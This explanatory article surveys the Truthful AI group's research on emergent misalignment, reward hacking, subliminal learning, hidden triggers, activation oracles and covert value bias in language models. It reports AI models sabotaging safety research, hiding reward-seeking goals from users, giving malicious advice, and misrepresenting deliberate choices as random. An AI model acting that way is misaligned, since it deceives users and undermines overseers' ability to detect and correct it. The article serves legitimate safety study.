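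Song and colleagues therefore compared models that were nearly identical, including some that differed only in their random starting point. They tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction. For grammar, they asked each model which of two sentences was better English, then compared its answer with the probabilities it gave the two sentences. If models introspect, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model. Song and colleagues found no evidence that they did.

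This weakens the case for introspection but doesn't settle the question. Song and colleagues used no fine-tuning, and Binder and colleagues had also found little introspective ability without it. The 2025 paper did not include the obvious next test, which would be to repeat the *Looking Inward* experiment with two near-identical models, both fine-tuned to predict the same one of the two. The experiment in which GPT-4o's predictions followed its changed behavior is also harder to explain by differences between models.

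As of September 2025, Evans's home page listed no written reply, but it did list a June 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP about the experiments, including whether to fine-tune models for introspection at all. The group's next step was "Tell me about yourself", a 2025 paper on whether models can describe habits they have learned.

Other researchers have since tested whether models can detect what is happening inside them now, which is different from predicting their behavior in a hypothetical case. They alter a model's internal activity while it reads a text and ask whether it notices the change. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work, much of which weakens the case that models can introspect. Hahami and colleagues found that the alteration can make a model more likely to answer yes to any question, which makes yes-or-no tests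 unreliable. Lederman and Mahowald found that models can detect a disturbance without reliably identifying it.

In their own experiment, published in November 2026, Rubin and colleagues altered the open model OLMo 3 32B's internal representation of one of nine sentences and asked the model which one had changed. In the best setting, it was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% by guessing. But a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity scored 99.1%, and it beat chance even on untrained networks. The information was easy to extract, so the model could have found it without any general ability to introspect.

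Models can therefore report some things about their own internal activity, at least when researchers plant those things there. It is still unclear whether they can report their ordinary reasoning or their goals, which would matter most for safety.

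## Misalignment and unexpected generalization: the group in 2025 and 2026

After *Looking Inward*, the group tested whether a model could describe a habit it had learned from examples. For *Tell me about yourself*, published in January 2025, the researchers fine-tuned large models such as GPT-4o on examples of risky choices, like taking a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50, without using words like "risk". A model trained this way became more inclined to gamble, and when the researchers asked it to describe itself, it called its approach to decisions "bold" and "risk-seeking". This is closer to out-of-context reasoning about the model itself than to introspection as the earlier paper defined it, because a stronger model could have worked out the same fact from the same examples.

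The project led directly to the discovery of emergent misalignment, according to the researchers' account in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). To find out whether a model can detect if it is aligned, they fine-tuned one to write insecure code, which has flaws that hackers can exploit. The model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and then its own alignment at 40, and Evans recalled thinking that "maybe it really is misaligned".

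Jan Betley mentioned this to his wife, Anna Sztyber-Betley, a computer scientist at the Warsaw University of Technology, who suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe. The model refused, and gave malicious answers only when the researchers moved on to innocuous questions, such as what to do when bored. Betley called the result "a totally accidental finding". The misalignment itself was found by accident, but the team was looking for something like it because the model had given itself a low rating.

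### The insecure-code experiment

The team published the result in February 2025. The training data contained 6,000 requests for code, each followed by an answer with a security flaw. The user seems fairly inexperienced and never asks for the flaw, and the answer does not mention it. Nothing in the data concerns politics, violence or AI.

After fine-tuning, GPT-4o sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it advised a user who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins with antifreeze. It gave malicious answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The lower figure is probably the better guide to the model's general behavior, though both depend on the questions the researchers chose. The fine-tuned model could also give both good and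 malicious answers to the same question on different attempts.

Two control datasets helped isolate the cause. In one, the researchers kept the requests but removed the flaws from the code, and the misalignment disappeared. In the other, they kept the flawed code but had the user ask for it, for instance to get examples for a computer security class, and the misalignment mostly disappeared. The second control is more informative because it suggests that the misalignment came from giving flawed code to users who didn't know it was flawed, rather than from the flawed code alone.

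The team also compared the insecure-code model with "jailbroken" models, which were fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. It gave malicious answers to innocent questions much more often than they did, even though it had refused to help with napalm. Fine-tuning on numbers with negative associations, such as 666 and the neo-Nazi code 1488, instead of code had a similar effect.

Smaller models were less affected. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave misaligned answers less often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini gave none unless the researchers asked for code. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk published in April 2025, Evans reported a stronger effect in the newer GPT-4.1. He also reported the effect in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and in models not yet trained on human preferences.

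Few people seem to have expected this result. In *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, a mid-2026 interview by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Evans said the team had described the experiment to people and asked them to predict the outcome, and they did not expect what happened. He called this "a little survey", so it isn't strong evidence about the whole field, but he also knew of no theoretical argument that had predicted this kind of generalization.

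### The objection that the setup is contrived

No developer would deliberately train an assistant to slip security flaws into its users' code, so the experiment might show only that a saboteur with access to the training data can ruin a model. That would be a security problem rather than an alignment problem. Evans accepted that the original setup was "somewhat artificial".

The best reply comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. As Evans described the work to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's researchers trained a Claude model using something close to the company's normal training for coding, in which a model is scored on programming tasks. Some of the tasks had a loophole that let the model get a high score without doing the work. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in ways that had nothing to do with coding. When the researchers had it help with safety research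 in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work. When asked about its goals, it sometimes wrote in its private reasoning that it really wanted as much reward as possible, and then told the user that it wanted to be helpful.

The researchers knew the loopholes were there, so this experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training goes wrong this way. But it removes the most artificial part of the original experiment, because a model can learn to cheat for a higher score while its developers are trying to teach it to program. The group's *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) found that even learning to cheat on harmless tasks can generalize to misaligned behavior.

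Evans gave another example that researchers had not set up. AI companies keep internal versions of their models that answer every request, including harmful ones, to measure what the models can do. Some of Anthropic's turned out to be somewhat misaligned, with malicious tendencies of their own that the company had not intended. These models never reach the public, but staff use them while developing the next generation.

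Other groups found the effect easy to produce. Researchers at Imperial College London fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. These models gave malicious answers 40% of the time, which Quanta Magazine compared with 5.9% in the original work, and were also more coherent. Maarten Buyl, a computer scientist at Ghent University who was not involved in the work, took the original result as a sign that current alignment methods are "highly superficial". Sara Hooker, who leads a research lab at the AI company Cohere, thought that understanding this fragility would help developers find more reliable methods.

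### Partial explanations and hidden misalignment

Evans does not claim to have a full explanation. A language model learns to imitate every kind of character in its training text, and developers then teach it one more, the helpful assistant. Evans's best guess is that when fine-tuning on insecure code changes this assistant, it may more easily become generally malicious, because human writing contains many such characters and few who are malicious about Python but kind about everything else.

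OpenAI found some support for this. Its researchers identified a pattern inside a model that becomes more active when the misaligned behavior appears, and they called it a "misaligned persona". They also found that further fine-tuning can reverse the misalignment. In some of their reasoning models, the written reasoning mentioned adopting a "bad boy persona".

The persona account leaves unclear why models don't learn just the narrow habit, which Evans pointed out neural networks are capable of doing. It also leaves unclear why some models become more misaligned than others. Evans suspects that weaker models do not fully understand what is wrong with giving a naive user flawed code, but he thinks there are other reasons that are harder to identify. Even the same model trained twice on the same data can end up misaligned to different degrees. Evans thinks the relation between a model's capability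 and its misalignment is not well understood.

In his April 2025 talk, Evans had suggested, as a complementary explanation, that the fine-tuning rewards malice in one area while nothing pushes the model to stay aligned elsewhere. If so, mixing good data into the fine-tuning set should help. In work on "conditional misalignment" published in 2026, the group tested this and two other remedies: training the model on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that the bad behavior is acceptable in this case, so that the training is less likely to change its character.

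All three made models look almost fully aligned on standard questions, but the misalignment returned when a prompt resembled the original bad data. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on ordinary recipes mixed with a small number of fish and seafood recipes that contained an undisclosed poison. The model gave sensible advice on making money quickly, such as freelancing, but when asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships.

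This makes the model misbehave less often, but the misbehavior is harder to find, since a tester would have no reason to ask about the sea. Evans still thinks developers need to test behavior in as wide a range of situations as possible, because methods for finding misalignment by looking inside a network do not yet work well.

### Traits that spread through harmless data

The insecure-code data at least contained the bad behavior. In later experiments, the group looked for cases where the data contained nothing for a filter to remove.

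In subliminal learning (2025), a trait passes from one model to another through data that appears unrelated to it. The researchers gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it continue about 10,000 sequences of numbers. They filtered out any numbers possibly linked to owls and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student then favored owls about 60% of the time. The effect was much stronger when both models came from the same original model, which suggests that the numbers don't contain a hidden message that any reader could decode. Evans's intuition is that a preference for owls slightly changes how a particular network writes numbers, so training a near-copy to write those numbers also shifts its animal preferences. This matters because companies often train cheaper models on the output of larger ones. According to Evans, Google DeepMind has seen an unwanted habit, denying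 that the year was 2026, pass between two Gemini models despite filtering. Those models had been trained separately, so he considers the effect related but not the same.

In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on roughly 200 questions about birds, with answers that used names common in the 19th century but not today. The model unexpectedly began to behave as if it lived in that century, naming the electric telegraph as a recent invention and expressing the period's views about women. Not all models do this, and the group doesn't know why.

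The researchers then deliberately built a more harmful version. They collected 90 facts that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a taste for Wagner. None of the facts is political, and none identifies him on its own. A model fine-tuned on them gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political aims. When the facts made up only 3% of the data and had their own formatting, the model behaved normally until a question used the same formatting. Evans said the team had adjusted the setup to get this result, and that it is unclear whether anything like it would happen by accident. The bird names are better evidence on that point, because someone might have good reasons to want a model to use old names.

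In May 2026 the group reported a simpler failure in "Negation Neglect", which is listed among Owain Evans's forum posts. Models trained on documents that labeled a claim as false came to treat the claim as true. A developer who adds corrections to false documents may therefore still teach a model the falsehoods.

### Reading a model's internal state

The group has also worked on detecting such changes by examining a model's internal activity. For *Persona vectors* (2025), a collaboration with Anthropic, the researchers had a model write pairs of answers, one that showed a trait such as flattery or malice and one that did not. They used the difference in the model's internal activity between the two to increase or decrease the trait. Too large an adjustment produces gibberish, and Evans cautioned that the method lets researchers control a trait without understanding how the model represents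 it.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's internal activity as input and answer questions about it in plain English. The two can be copies of the same model. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) reported in *Activation Oracles* that it matched or beat the best existing methods on tests of finding hidden information in models. For example, it could help recover a secret word that a model had been trained not to reveal. Evans later described the results as mixed, because an oracle always produces fluent sentences, some of which are made up. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) pointed out that an oracle may also reconstruct the text the model was reading and answer from that, in which case a good score would not show that it had read the model's thoughts. The paper proposed partial fixes, including better training conversations and input from several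 layers of the network. On one set of tasks, though, specially trained oracles consistently failed to beat a linear probe, one of the simplest kinds of classifier.

### "Value Leakage" and the return to honesty

In July 2026 the group published work much closer to Evans's concerns at Oxford. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) studied commercial models without further fine-tuning and found that a model's values can bias its answers against the user's wishes, often with no sign of this in the answer or the written reasoning.

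In one task, models estimated the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above some threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. The researchers then reversed the rule and compared the estimates. Most models shifted toward the good cause to some degree. In one example, the money would go to the good cause if Claude Opus 4.6 gave a figure below 40 million. In its reasoning, the model started at 54 million and went down through 48 million and 41 million to 36 million, while repeatedly promising an honest estimate. A Qwen model wrote openly that it should aim for the good cause.

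Other tasks were more realistic. When a user asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability if the user was considering investing in Anthropic than if the user was considering OpenAI. Its answers often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely disclosed that the conflict had changed the estimate. The GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a slight bias against Google. In a grading task, the researchers had coding agents score texts that one model had written but that were labeled with the names of several. Every agent gave higher marks to texts attributed to more capable models. Telling the agents to be fair removed the bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex.

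Betley and colleagues cite the 2021 paper on truthful AI for the standard that these models fail to meet. Their method also avoids a problem in that paper, which had recommended truthfulness over honesty because nobody could check what a system believes. The researchers changed a detail that should make no difference and checked whether the answer changed, so they did not need to know the true number of giraffe spots or what the model believed it to be.

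It is less clear that the models are being dishonest in the 2021 sense. A model that doesn't know its values are affecting its estimate is sincerely mistaken about itself, much like the system that believes the Earth is flat. Betley and colleagues avoid the question by calling the bias covert if the model's statements would mislead a user who took them at face value. In another of their tasks, some models came closer to plain dishonesty. When asked to choose at random between two leisure activities, they presented the choice as random even though their reasoning indicated they had deliberately picked the one they preferred.

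The researchers designed all the tasks for the paper, and many of the biases are small. They warned against using the results to rank models, partly because a model with weaker values has less to leak. They also developed most of the tests on Claude, which probably makes Claude Opus look worse than it would in a neutral comparison.

### The organization in 2026

*Value Leakage* has eight authors, seven of whom list Truthful AI as an affiliation: Betley, Sztyber-Betley, Johannes Treutlein, Jan Dubiński, Harry Mayne, Karol Gałązka and Evans. Three of the seven also list other institutions, and some may be fellows or part-time collaborators, so this isn't a staff list. James Chua is not an author, but in September 2025 Evans named him as a contact for people who wanted to work with the group. The group seems to have become more than Evans and a changing set of visitors.

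Evans was then recruiting mainly through the Astra Fellowship, which offered six months of funding, and visas for people from outside the United States. Fellows would work in the group's Berkeley offices, and he expected to hire some of them permanently. He was also looking for experienced research scientists.

People still leave quickly, often for AI companies. Alex Cloud and Minh Le, who were listed first on the subliminal learning paper, were at Anthropic by September 2025. Felix Binder had gone to Meta, and Martín Soto, who co-wrote the emergent misalignment paper, had joined the UK's AI Security Institute. Treutlein moved in the opposite direction. Evans's page listed him at Anthropic before he appeared as a Truthful AI author.

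The group's closest company ties are with Anthropic. Evans and Samuel Marks of Anthropic jointly supervised the activation oracle project, and Karvonen and colleagues included experiments on Claude Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. The group has still published unflattering results about Claude. Evans also advises Apollo Research.

Despite its collaborations, the group lacks access to the tools companies use to turn a raw model into a finished assistant, Evans told 80,000 Hours. This makes it harder to study the reverse of emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow good behavior makes a model behave better in general. The group can fine-tune a finished model, but a company decides whether to test an idea in its full training process, as was the case with the cheating experiment.

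Good Ventures updated the listed amount of the 2023 founding grant in July 2025, which may reflect new money or only a correction to its records. It is unclear who has paid for the group's work since then.

The group's descriptions of its purpose differ somewhat. On their MATS page, Evans and colleagues still offer projects on dangerous capabilities and detecting deception, much as they did in 2024. In September 2025, Evans's home page listed his focus as emergent misalignment, out-of-context reasoning, deception and situational awareness. The list no longer included truthfulness and honesty, which he had listed a year earlier, although the group returned to research on honesty within a year.
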